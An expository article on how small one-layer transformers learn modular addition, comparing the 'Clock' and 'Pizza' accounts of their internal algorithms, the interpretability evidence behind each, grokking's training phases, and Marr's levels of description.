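# Distinct learned algorithms behind identical modular arithmetic in small transformers

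## The addition task, the networks and the question they raise

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number called the modulus, and keeping the remainder. Small neural networks learn to do it without error. Two such networks can answer every sum correctly, yet researchers who analyzed them have reported different procedures inside. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) described a procedure, later called the Clock, that adds angles on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that networks of almost the same design often use another procedure, the Pizza, which averages two points on the circle.

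McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, later argued that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further, arguing that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally in trained networks. On the 2023 reading, identical answers can come from two different computations. If the 2025 papers are right, careful researchers mistook one algorithm for two even though they looked inside very small networks. On either reading, we can ask what one of these networks computes, and whether the sums it gets right or the way its parts produce them would settle the question.

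### Addition on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). The networks do the same kind of addition on the numbers from 0 to p − 1, where the modulus p is a prime number larger than 12. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 in their main experiment, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59.

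The task is small enough to test completely. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, and with p = 59 there are 3,481, so a computer can run a trained network on all of them in moments. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the behavioural study of a model as the study of its input–output pairs on a finite test set. For a language model that set is always a tiny sample of what users might type, but here it can include every possible input, so testing can show whether two networks always give the same answers.

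A network could also get every sum right by memorising the answers, so the researchers keep some pairs out of training. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800 sums, and tested on the remaining 8,900 or so. Their networks mastered the training sums early but did poorly on the others for thousands of passes through the data, then reached nearly 100% on those too after about 10,000 passes. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Memorisation is enough for a few unseen sums, because a + b equals b + a. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a network still in its memorising phase correctly answered its training sums with the two numbers swapped, but got every other unseen sum wrong. To answer the rest, a network needs some general procedure. Zhong and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and discarded the minority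 of runs that scored below 100% on the other 20%, so the perfect accuracy of their networks is partly a result of that selection.

### One sum through a one-layer transformer

A transformer is the type of network behind today's language models. Language models have many layers, but most of the networks discussed here have only one. The main network of Nanda and colleagues processes the sum 55 + 71 as follows.

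The input is three tokens: 55, 71 and an equals sign. The network has a learned vector, a list of 128 numbers, for each token, called the token's *embedding*. It adds a second learned vector to the embedding to mark the token's position in the input. The design doesn't encode the fact that 55 is one less than 56. The embeddings start out random, so any order among them has to come from training.

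The network produces its answer at the position of the equals sign, so information about 55 and 71 has to reach that position. *Attention* carries it there. Each of four attention heads computes a score for each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and adds to the equals sign's vector a blend of the three tokens' transformed vectors in those proportions. Nanda and colleagues found that the equals sign's own share was between 0.1% and 0.4%, so practically the whole blend comes from the two numbers. The weights also depend on which numbers they are. A head therefore multiplies one quantity that varies with the input by another, and this makes attention a place where a network could multiply. Zhong and colleagues built one of their two types of network with this possibility removed. In that type the attention weights are constant, and the layer can do no more than add the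 two transformed vectors together. (Their main networks also lack the equals sign and give the answer at the second number; when they put the sign back, the results were very similar.)

The next layer has 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 128 numbers now at the answer position and adds a constant to get its *preactivation*. An operation called *ReLU* then replaces negative preactivations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

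A final set of weights turns the 512 neuron outputs into 113 scores, called *logits*, one for each possible answer from 0 to 112. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit. For 55 + 71, a trained network's answer is 13.

These networks can do modular addition only if they combine the two inputs in a nonlinear step. Suppose that the attention weights were constant and there were no ReLU. Each logit would then be the sum of one amount that depends only on the first number and another that depends only on the second. To see why such a network must fail, add up the logits of the correct answers over the whole table, and then add up the logits of the answers that are one too high. Each possible answer is correct exactly once in every row and every column, so the two totals contain the same amounts and must be equal. The correct logit therefore cannot be the larger one everywhere.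 He and colleagues tested this on a simpler network without attention, trained with p = 23. When they replaced ReLU after training with a function that passes every number through unchanged, accuracy fell from 100% to 4.1%, about what guessing among 23 answers would give. The accounts of the Clock and the Pizza differ over which nonlinear step combines the inputs and what that step does.

### Circles, waves and frequencies

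Researchers found circles in the learned embeddings. On a circle of radius 1, each number n from 0 to 112 sits n/113 of a full turn anticlockwise from the rightmost point. The point's horizontal position is the cosine of the angle and its vertical position is the sine, so two coordinates are enough to locate a number. The number 55 sits at about 175.2 degrees and 71 at about 226.2, which add up to 401.4 degrees. Since a full turn returns to the same point, this is the same position as 41.4 degrees, where 13 sits, and 13 is the remainder when 55 + 71 is divided by 113.

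Consecutive numbers need not be adjacent on the circle. A circle of *frequency* k places n at k × n/113 of a turn, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. Plotted against n, each coordinate is a wave that repeats k times. Nanda and colleagues found that their main network uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 1 lies about 45 degrees from 0, and the numbers closest to 0 are 8 and 105.

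One circle would be enough in principle. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) gives a compact version of the standard description: at each frequency k the logit of a candidate answer c receives a contribution proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

and the network adds these contributions up over its frequencies. (In the Pizza account a further factor, the same for every candidate, makes the wave higher or lower.) The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. At frequency 1, however, the candidates next to it score 0.998, a margin so thin that slight noise could reverse the order.

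A higher frequency does not widen the gap between the correct answer and the best wrong candidate. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use pictures of the wave to explain the trade-off. At a higher frequency, the peak at the correct answer is sharper, but the wave has other peaks elsewhere. Because 113 is prime, those other peaks fall between whole numbers, so no wrong candidate ties exactly with the correct answer. The best wrong candidate still scores 0.998 at every frequency, but which candidates reach that score changes. If the correct answer is 13, the runners-up are 12 and 14 at frequency 1, and 69 and 70, about half of 113 away from 13, at frequency 2.

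Combining circles works because a wrong answer that nearly ties with the correct one on one circle does badly on others. If the five frequencies of Nanda and colleagues carry equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6. The effect is like a majority vote, according to He and colleagues, in which every neuron contributes a distorted score at a single frequency and the distortions largely cancel in the sum. Networks that rely on one frequency exist, as McCracken and colleagues note, but they are rare, occur at extreme training settings, and separate right answers from wrong ones by small margins.

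### Taking a network apart

Training produces a network with roughly 230,000 learned numbers but no description of what they do. To *reverse engineer* the network is to work out such a description from the numbers. The field that attempts this for neural networks is called mechanistic interpretability. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), researchers generally find the smallest part of the network that drives the behaviour, then attach an algorithm to it as its interpretation. Some instead start with a candidate algorithm and look for a match in the network. This second approach can be tempting for modular addition, because the familiar way of adding hours on a clock suggests a candidate.

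The main tool for checking an interpretation is *ablation*, which means removing a part of the network, or replacing its activity with a neutral value such as its average, and seeing how the output changes. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses. Ablating a part shows that it is necessary if performance collapses, and ablating everything else shows that the part is sufficient if performance survives. Nanda and colleagues used ablation early on to simplify their problem. A transformer has a bypass that carries information around the neuron layer, and when they set its contribution to zero, accuracy did not change. The loss, a finer measure of error that also reflects the network's confidence, roughly quadrupled, but from such a low level that they could leave the bypass out of their explanation and treat the logits as weighted sums of the 512 neuron outputs.

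An ablation needs a comparison, because almost any damage may hurt a network. In the experiments in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the researchers kept or removed the strongest frequencies in a network's first layer, then did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen frequencies, averaging over 20 draws. They found that the networks relied on a small set of frequencies. Such a result shows which frequencies the answers depend on but not what procedure uses them, since a Clock and a Pizza would both fail without their circles.

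### Levels of description and two views of computation

The usual vocabulary for this kind of disagreement comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information. The top level is the function, which covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The middle level is the algorithm, which covers how the system represents its inputs and the steps it takes from them to the output. The lowest level is the physical implementation. For example, a cash register's function is to add prices, its algorithm may be to add digit by digit and carry, and its implementation may be gears or transistors. For the networks, nobody disputes that the function is a + b modulo p. The implementation is a particular set of weights running on a particular chip, and it differs between any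 two training runs. The disagreement over the Clock and the Pizza is about the algorithm.

A task usually has many possible solutions, so a model's success at it does not reveal how the model succeeds. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, describe this as a common motive for looking inside networks and cite the work of Zhong and colleagues. The middle level, that of the algorithm, has no sharp boundaries, though. McCracken and colleagues give the example of breadth-first search, a standard method for exploring a network of linked points by visiting all the near ones before the far ones. One programmer may write it with a queue and another with a linked list, and the resulting machine code may look very different, yet both have written breadth-first search. Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms or only different implementations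 of the same one depends on how much detail belongs to an algorithm.

Marr's scheme sorts descriptions into levels, but it doesn't include an account of what makes a middle-level description true. Two philosophical views differ on this. Both began as views about minds and what makes it true that someone has a certain belief, and here they apply to computation.

*Interpretationism* holds that the best overall interpretation of a system's behaviour determines what the system computes or believes. On this view, someone believes that it will rain if that belief is part of the interpretation that makes the most sense of what they say and do, even if no separate item in their head corresponds to it. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett developed the best-known versions.

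*Realism* here is the view that a system's internal causal organisation determines what it computes or believes. On this view, two systems could behave identically and still compute in different ways, just as one pupil might work out a sum while another recalls the answer from memory. This realism is unrelated to Hilary Putnam's "internal realism", which is a doctrine about truth.

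## The Clock account of how the network adds

Nanda and colleagues (2023) gave the first full account of the procedure inside one of these networks. An earlier version appeared in an online post by Nanda and Lieberum (2022), *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*. Nanda wrote that the idea for the algorithm came only from reverse engineering the weights. In the 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues said that they had fully reverse engineered the algorithm, and took this as a demonstration that researchers can fully reverse engineer trained networks. They called the Clock "Fourier multiplication".

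### From two numbers to a score

The procedure runs separately at each frequency k that the network uses. Let w stand for 2πk/p, the angle in radians from one number to the next on that frequency's circle. The network begins by giving each input its two coordinates on the circle:

a → cos(wa), sin(wa)

b → cos(wb), sin(wb)

This needs no calculation, because the embedding works as a lookup table, which can hold cosines and sines as well as any other values.

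The network then has to combine the two angles into one. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the combined angle:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the same point for a + b as for its remainder modulo 113, so the network never has to subtract 113. The hard part for a neural network is the multiplication. Each term on the right-hand side is the product of a quantity that depends on a and one that depends on b, and no weighted sum can compute such a product.

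The score of each candidate answer c then follows from a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

Scoring a candidate c also involves products, but cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each c. The network can store them as weights in its last layer, so it can compute a candidate's total score over the frequencies with only a weighted sum.

A smaller modulus makes it possible to follow the steps by hand. With p = 5, the answer to 3 + 4 is 2. At frequency 1, consecutive numbers are 72 degrees apart, so 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.81 and −0.59 for the number 3, and 0.31 and −0.95 for the number 4. The identities give:

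cosine of the sum: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81

sine of the sum: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59

These are the coordinates of 144 degrees, which is where 2 sits. Frequency 2 works the same way, with steps of 144 degrees. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
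| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With p = 113 and only five frequencies, the cancellation is less even but works the same way. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a candidate that is 8 too high. It scores 0.998 at frequency 14, almost as much as the correct answer, but −0.990 at frequency 35. A candidate that is 16 too high scores well at both of these frequencies, so another frequency, such as 52, has to bring its total down.

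The scheme also extends to multiplication. Apart from zero, every remainder modulo a prime is a power of a single base number, so multiplying two remainders means adding their exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a transformer that learns modular multiplication this way, applying the same cosine scores to the exponents.

### The evidence in the main network

Nanda and colleagues first looked for waves in their main network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and gives the strength of each one. For p = 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies, because k and 113 − k produce the same cosine wave. The embedding had appreciable strength at only six of them. Five of the six, namely 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, also appeared in the later parts of the network, and the researchers called these the key frequencies. (The sixth was 31. Nanda and Lieberum could not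 say why the embedding contains it when the neurons make no use of it.)

The attention weights, neuron outputs and logits also rose and fell in waves as the inputs changed. Describing the logits over all pairs of inputs could require 12,769 wave components, but only 20 had a significant size, all at the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues called this evidence suggestive. Such regularity is unlikely to arise by chance, but it would appear in any network that uses circles, whatever the network does with them.

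More specific evidence came from the weights that connect the neurons to the logits. These form a table with 113 rows and 512 columns, which the researchers could reproduce from ten patterns with an error below 0.55%. The patterns are a cosine wave and a sine wave over the candidate answers for each of the five key frequencies. Each pattern goes with one weighted sum of the neuron outputs, called a *direction*, so the last layer in effect takes only ten numbers from the 512 neurons. On the Clock account, these should be cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at each key frequency.

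The researchers computed all ten for every pair of inputs. At frequency 14, for example, the number that should be the cosine of the sum was mainly

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb).

In the identity, the two products have equal weights and opposite signs, and those in the network nearly match this pattern. Over the ten directions, the predicted functions accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across input pairs. The researchers then fitted the logits with a weighted sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which accounted for 95% of their variance. Replacing the network's logits with this formula lowered the loss on unseen sums. These results are good evidence for the scoring formula and for what the last layer receives, but they do not show how the neurons produce the right products.

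For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency, made up of sines, cosines and products of two of them, accounted for more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation. These neurons therefore fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the group for frequency 14 affect the logits only through waves of frequency 14. The 2022 post also mentions a group with no particular frequency, whose use Nanda could not explain.

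The last kind of evidence came from ablation. The loss in these tests is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct answer, averaged over the sums. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their one-frequency formulas | 0.00000025 |
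| Keep only the parts of those formulas that follow cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) | 0.00000006 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neuron outputs | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten key directions from the neuron outputs | 5.27 |

Removing every frequency except the key ones from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the other frequencies were probably noise. When the researchers removed frequencies one at a time, only removing a key frequency hurt performance. Removing the ten key directions made the network perform worse than if it gave every answer equal probability. The ablations show that the network depends on these ten directions and needs little else from its neurons. But these ablations all came after the ReLU, so they would have given the same results if the network had produced the same ten numbers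 in a different way.

Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on other networks. Four that differed from the main one only in their random starting weights each used a different set of three or four key frequencies. The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the share of pairs used for training. They concluded that every network that generalised used some version of the algorithm, provided that they had trained it with *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training. The cosine formula fit some networks better than others. It accounted for between 91% and 99% of the variance in the logits of the networks trained on 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 90% of the pairs, but only 63.9% in a network trained on 80%.

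### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could look for the same procedure earlier in its training. They defined two measures to do this.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when one keeps only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in the logits. If it is low, the Clock procedure already works, even if other activity in the network outweighs it. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training sums when one deletes only the key frequencies. The reasoning is that memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so the deletion should barely affect a network that relies on memory but should make one that relies on the Clock fail.

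In the main network the two measures divide training into three phases:

- *Memorisation* lasted for about the first 1,400 passes through the data. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, and the network did badly on unseen sums.
- *Circuit formation* lasted until about pass 9,400. The ordinary losses on training sums and unseen sums stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The weights became smaller overall.
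- *Cleanup* lasted until about pass 14,000. The loss on unseen sums suddenly dropped, and the weights shrank sharply.

The network had therefore already learned a general procedure before its sudden improvement. The improvement came when weight decay removed the memorised answers that had been interfering with that procedure.

For about 8,000 passes, the network kept answering its training sums correctly while the mechanism behind the answers changed. A memorising mechanism and a generalising one can agree on all the training data, and here only the held-out sums distinguish them. This test cannot distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both are general procedures that get every sum right.

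Nanda and colleagues offer an explanation, which they label as speculation, of why training moves from one mechanism to the other. Memorising takes more weight for every additional sum, while a general procedure costs the same however many sums there are. Weight decay penalises large weights, so beyond a certain amount of data it favours the general procedure. Their other experiments fit this picture:

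- With 60% or more of the pairs, networks generalised at once. With 10% or 20%, they had not done so after 40,000 passes.
- With p = 53, where there are far fewer sums to memorise, networks never generalised at the usual setting of weight decay but did so when it was five times stronger.
- Without weight decay the networks did not grok at all, unless the researchers used a substitute such as dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

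He and colleagues later divided the process differently, into memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation. They tracked the frequencies inside each neuron of their network without attention (p = 23). Each neuron starts with a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, which grow at different speeds. The one that starts out strongest and best aligned with the neuron's output weights eventually dominates. This would explain why networks with different random starting weights end up with different key frequencies. In the first generalising stage, weight decay prunes the weaker frequencies while the dominant one keeps growing, and the loss on unseen sums falls steeply. In the last stage, weight decay is the main force, and accuracy rises slowly towards 100%.

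In both accounts, weight decay removes what memorisation left behind. Nanda and colleagues found that the weights as a whole were already shrinking when the general procedure took shape, while He and colleagues found that they were still growing. The two groups used different networks and training settings, so each may be right about its own case.

### The step without a derivation

The angle-sum identities require multiplication, and Nanda and colleagues say only that the network does this in "the attention and MLP layers" (the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the layer of neurons). They worked out how attention contributes. In each head, the share of attention that goes to the first number is roughly 0.5, plus a wave in a, minus the same wave in b. In two of the four heads, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52, the vectors that the head carries to the answer position are waves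 of the same frequency as its attention, so weighting the vectors by the attention produces the kind of products the identities require.

The remaining two heads produce no net products. Their attention varies in opposite ways while they carry nearly the same vectors, so the variation cancels. Together they pass on a stronger copy of the embeddings. If this description is right, attention supplies products at only two of the five key frequencies, and the ReLU layer must compute the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

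It is not obvious how ReLU could multiply anything. In the 2022 post Nanda called this use of it "very surprising" and the details "highly convoluted", and gave a numerical approximation:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(ka) + cos(kb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(ka) + 0.695 cos(kb) + 0.43 cos(ka)cos(kb)

(The k here is the angle called w above.) The input is a sum of two waves, and the output includes a term with their product. The approximation is rough. When both cosines are 1, the true value is 2.5 and the formula gives 2.53, but when both are −1, the true value is 0 and the formula gives −0.25. The approximation shows that a ReLU neuron can supply a product, but it doesn't explain why the unwanted terms from hundreds of neurons cancel and leave the combination that the identities require.

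Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) address this gap in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. One of them, Lawrence Chan, was also an author of the 2023 paper. They point out that the earlier work described the neuron layer's inputs and outputs but treated the layer itself as a black box. Running the layer on every input can confirm that it computes the right function, but in their view this explains nothing about how the layer works, because the resulting description is no simpler than the layer. For networks with constant attention, they derive an explanation in which the sum over many neurons approximates an integral.

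Other work on networks without attention has narrowed down what ReLU contributes. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU after training with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100%, but with the cube it fell to 3.6%. They concluded that the important part of ReLU is the part that gives the same output for a number and its negative. Squaring illustrates how such a part can help, since the square of cos(wa) + cos(wb) contains the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a layer of ReLU neurons, each receiving one wave from each input with randomly shifted starting points, gives the right answer with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

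So a network can do the whole multiplication without attention. This does not show how the work is divided in a network with both attention and an MLP, like the one in the 2023 paper. *The Discrete-Log Clock* still attributes the identities to the two layers together. Zhong and colleagues assigned the multiplication in the Clock to attention, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reject this version. The 2023 claim of full reverse engineering was thus too strong. Nanda later conceded this in a review of the post, writing that "even this model has some details we didn't fully understand".

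### A similar pattern in an image generator

Similar trigonometric features have since appeared in a diffusion model, a kind of network that produces images by gradually removing noise. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the model in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*. They used the letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23.

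When each letter always had the same picture, the model grokked, much as the transformers had. Its attention layer used four frequencies, 1, 3, 7 and 9. Kim and colleagues then examined the neurons' preactivations, which are the values before the model applies GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU. These were mostly products of two waves, with little left of the waves in a single input. Along the directions that should carry cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), the trigonometric identities accounted for 87% to 96% of the variance at the four frequencies and at most 1% at any other. The researchers attribute the products to attention, which would mean that this network multiplies before its neurons apply their nonlinearity.

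The evidence is less direct than in the 2023 study. A model that generates pictures has no logits, so the researchers could not read the directions from the final weights. They instead estimated the directions from the model's activity when it was given the correct picture.

Kim and colleagues also trained a larger version on 256 different pictures of each letter. It learned the task only after they added a layer of neurons before the attention layer, and then drew the right letter about 95% of the time. To find out when the model does the arithmetic, they replaced the answer with a wrong letter, partly covered in noise, and let the model continue. When they did this early in the 50 drawing steps, the model could still replace the wrong letter with the right one. From step 20 onwards it never did, and around that point the concentration on a few frequencies also broke down. These interventions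 changed the picture rather than the frequencies inside the model, so they are weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues' ablations that the model relies on the waves. Kim and colleagues leave open how far the mechanism extends beyond modular addition.

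## The Pizza account and its evidence for a second algorithm

The Clock has to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other. Zhong and colleagues took attention to be the part of the network that does this, and asked what happens when attention cannot multiply. They compared two one-layer transformers: Model A, whose constant attention can only add, and Model B, which has ordinary learned attention. Both models place the numbers on circles and get every sum right. The researchers concluded that Model B runs the Clock and that Model A runs a different procedure, which they called the Pizza. (One sentence at the start of the paper's fourth section swaps the two names.)

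### Midpoints and slices

Like the Clock, the Pizza starts with each input at a point on a circle. The network then averages the two points to get their midpoint. The Clock's points stay on the circle, whereas these midpoints lie inside it, like the toppings on a pizza.

Zhong and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 12-hour clock face. Six pairs of hours add up to 5 (mod 12). On a face of radius 1, their midpoints are as follows:

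| Pair | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | between 2 and 3 | 0.97 |
| 1 and 4 | between 2 and 3 | 0.71 |
| 12 and 5 | between 2 and 3 | 0.26 |
| 11 and 6 | between 8 and 9 | 0.26 |
| 10 and 7 | between 8 and 9 | 0.71 |
| 9 and 8 | between 8 and 9 | 0.97 |

All six midpoints lie on one straight line through the centre. The midpoints of pairs that add up to 6 lie on another line, 15 degrees further round, and each of the 12 possible answers has its own line. The points closer to one line than to any other form two opposite slices, so the face divides into 24 slices. A network can find the sum by working out which pair of slices contains the midpoint. With p = 59 there are 118 slices.

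The procedure is unreliable near the centre, where all the slices meet. The hours 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, so the midpoint can't be used to tell which answer is right. When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close. With p = 59, the midpoint of the most nearly opposite numbers is only 0.027 from the centre, and a little noise can push it into the wrong slice.

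### Doubling an angle with ReLU

Two more identities from school trigonometry turn the coordinates of the midpoint into products. With w = 2πk/p as before,

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · sin(w(a + b)/2)

The last factor in each line gives a direction at half the angle of the sum. The factor the lines share, cos(w(a − b)/2), depends only on the difference between the inputs. Its absolute value is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When it is negative, the midpoint lies in the opposite direction. For example, half of 11 + 1 is 6, but the midpoint of 11 and 1 lies towards 12.

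The network must double the midpoint's angle to get the full angle w(a + b), which it uses to score the candidates. Doubling also removes the confusion between opposite sides, because angles half a turn apart become a full turn apart and so point in the same direction.

The exact formula for doubling an angle, cos 2t = cos²t − sin²t, uses squares. Zhong and colleagues point out that absolute values do nearly as well:

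|cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t

Both sides are 1 at 0 degrees, 0 at 45 degrees and −1 at 90 degrees, and they never differ by more than about 0.17. Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Applied to the midpoint's coordinates, the approximation gives roughly |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b)). The same step with the axes turned by 45 degrees gives the matching sine. The last layer then combines the two with its stored values of cos(wc) and sin(wc), as in the Clock, and each candidate c scores

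|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Clock's score is the second factor alone.

The sum 3 + 4 = 2 (mod 5), used above for the Clock, shows how well the approximation works. At frequency 1, the points for 3 and 4 are (−0.81, −0.59) and (0.31, −0.95), so their midpoint is (−0.25, −0.77).

cosine part: 0.25 − 0.77 = −0.52

sine part: (|−0.25 − 0.77| − |−0.25 + 0.77|)/√2 = (1.02 − 0.52)/√2 = 0.35

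These coordinates point in the direction of 145.8 degrees. The number 2 sits at 144 degrees, so it gets the highest score.

For Zhong and colleagues, the key difference between the procedures is the nonlinear operation each needs, which is multiplication for the Clock and only absolute values for the Pizza. A network could also find the slice by directly measuring how far the midpoint lies along each candidate's line. The researchers say that networks do not commonly do this and that it would produce a different pattern of logits.

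The extra factor is hard to avoid once a network has added its inputs. Zhong and colleagues prove that any weighted sum of the four coordinates that treats a and b alike must contain cos(w(a − b)/2). They therefore identify the Pizza by its pattern in the logits rather than by the exact circuit that produces it, so two networks with different circuits can both count as Pizzas.

### Two measures for telling the procedures apart

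Zhong and colleagues turned the differences between the two formulas into two measures that a computer can calculate for any trained network.

*Gradient symmetricity* compares how the two inputs affect a logit. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding gives how fast the logit changes as each number in the embedding changes. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, the researchers computed one gradient for each input and took the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They averaged this over 100 random combinations of a, b and c.

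In a Pizza, only the sum of the two embeddings matters, so a small change to either has the same effect and gradient symmetricity should be 1. The Clock formula for a single circle gives a similarity of cos(w(a − b)), which averages zero over all pairs. Model A scored 99.37% and Model B 33.36%. Model A's score is good evidence against the Clock, but it follows almost directly from the network's design, because the attention layer adds the two vectors. Model B's score is well below Model A's but well above the zero expected of an ideal Clock.

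*Distance irrelevance* concerns the logit of the correct answer. In a Pizza this logit should be high when the inputs are close together on the circles and low when they are nearly opposite. For each difference d, the researchers took the standard deviation of the correct logits over all pairs with a − b = d. They averaged these values over d, then divided by the standard deviation over all pairs:

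distance irrelevance = (average spread among pairs with the same difference) / (spread among all pairs)

An ideal Pizza scores 0, because pairs with the same difference have the same correct logit. In an ideal Clock, all correct logits are equal, so there is no spread and the ratio is undefined. Trained networks always have some spread, and if that spread is unrelated to the difference, the ratio is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. Zhong and colleagues report that Pizzas typically score between 0 and 0.4 and Clocks between 0.4 and 1.

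When the two measures disagree, the researchers identify a Pizza by its low distance irrelevance and use high gradient symmetricity only to rule out a Clock. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later found that neither measure always separates networks with constant attention from those with learned attention.

### Keeping one circle at a time

Zhong and colleagues also ran a more direct test, *circle isolation*, which changes the network's embeddings. They first found the principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most. In both models these come in pairs, and each pair forms a circle. They then removed everything from the embeddings except one or a few circles and ran the rest of the network unchanged.

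With a single circle, Model A answered 32.8% of all sums correctly. Its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, where the two numbers are nearly opposite on the circle, as the Pizza formula predicts. Model B's accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b. With three circles, Model A reached 91.4% and Model B 100%.

Model A's three circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44, so different sums are hard on each circle. At frequency 17, the most nearly opposite numbers differ by 26 or 33. At frequency 3 they differ by 10 or 49, and at frequency 44 by 2 or 57. So if a pair's midpoint is almost at the centre of one circle, it is further out on the other two. In the Clock, extra circles help separate the correct answer from the closest wrong answers. In Model A, they also provide a signal for sums on which one circle gives almost none.

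The researchers also compared the full output of Model A with both formulas. For each isolated circle, they calculated how much of the variance in all 59 × 59 × 59 logits each formula explained.

| Frequency | Pizza formula | Clock formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.18% | 75.41% |
| 3 | 99.18% | 75.62% |
| 44 | 99.28% | 75.38% |

The two formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would account for about 81% of the variance in the output of a perfect Pizza, so the figures for the Clock are not partial support for it. The Pizza formula explains nearly all of the variance that the Clock formula leaves unexplained, which is the strongest evidence that Model A's logits have the Pizza form.

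The evidence that Model B is a Clock is less complete, and the paper gives no such comparison of formulas for it. Model B's correct logits also varied with a + b after circle isolation, which the Clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the network adds the angles almost without noise and that the variation comes from an imperfect final scoring step.

### A second set of circles

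Zhong and colleagues found three further circles in Model A's embeddings, each with double the frequency of one of the main three. Doubling the frequency brings opposite numbers together, because half a turn becomes a full turn. The researchers call these *accompanying pizzas*. If w belongs to the main circle, the accompanying one adds the score

−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For numbers that are opposite on the main circle, the first part, −cos(w(a − b)), is 1, so the accompanying circle supports the correct answer where the main one gives no signal. For equal numbers it is −1, so the accompanying circle counts against the correct answer, but the main circle's signal is strongest there. This formula accounted for 97.2% to 97.7% of the variance in the logits when the researchers isolated the accompanying circles.

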